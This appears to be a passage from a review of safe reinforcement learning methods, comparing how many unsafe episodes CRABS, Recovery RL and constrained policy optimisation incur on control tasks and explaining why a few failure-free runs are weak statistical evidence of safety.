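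The competing methods had at least 80 unsafe episodes even on the simple pendulum, and hundreds on some tasks. Two of them, including Recovery RL, had also received 40,000 earlier steps of mixed safe and unsafe behaviour, which Luo and Ma did not count. In some runs of constrained policy optimisation, one of the competing methods, violations became much rarer once it had found a safe policy, but in others they continued until the computing budget ran out.

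CRABS reached reasonable rewards and learned faster at first, but an ordinary algorithm with no safety constraint ended with higher rewards on the two cart tasks. The comparison also reflects a difference in starting information, because CRABS was given a definition of failure in advance, whereas its competitors had to learn about danger from observed failures.

Luo and Ma don't claim a formal guarantee. The search for exits may miss one, and all the models may be wrong in the same way. Their tasks had only two to four state variables, and they found accurate models much harder to learn with more. Kushwaha and Biron still describe systems with many variables as the main obstacle to scaling up such methods.

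Another experiment shows how much the number of mistakes can depend on the initial safety policy. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) combines a policy that pursues goals with a safety policy that takes over near danger. On a cart-and-pole task, one safety policy led to no mistakes in three training runs, while the worst led to more than 25. With the settings examined, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, as did most of Recovery RL's maze failures. In a typical case, the networks' estimates of the danger differed widely just before the mistake, which suggests that the networks had been trained on little data from such states.

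A few runs without failures are also weak evidence of safety. If a method had a 50% chance of at least one failure per run, four runs would still all be free of failures about 6% of the time. If we treat all 16 CRABS runs as equally risky, the 95% upper limit on the chance of at least one failure per run is about 17%.

Longer runs give stronger evidence, but a flat curve over any finite run doesn't prove a constant bound. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, a constant failure rate of 0.3% is still just plausible, and it would produce about 3,000 failures in a million episodes. Even this calculation assumes that the learner no longer changes. The DQN in Adventure Seeker stopped falling, then fell repeatedly after more training. An experiment that ended before the falls resumed would have produced a flat curve.
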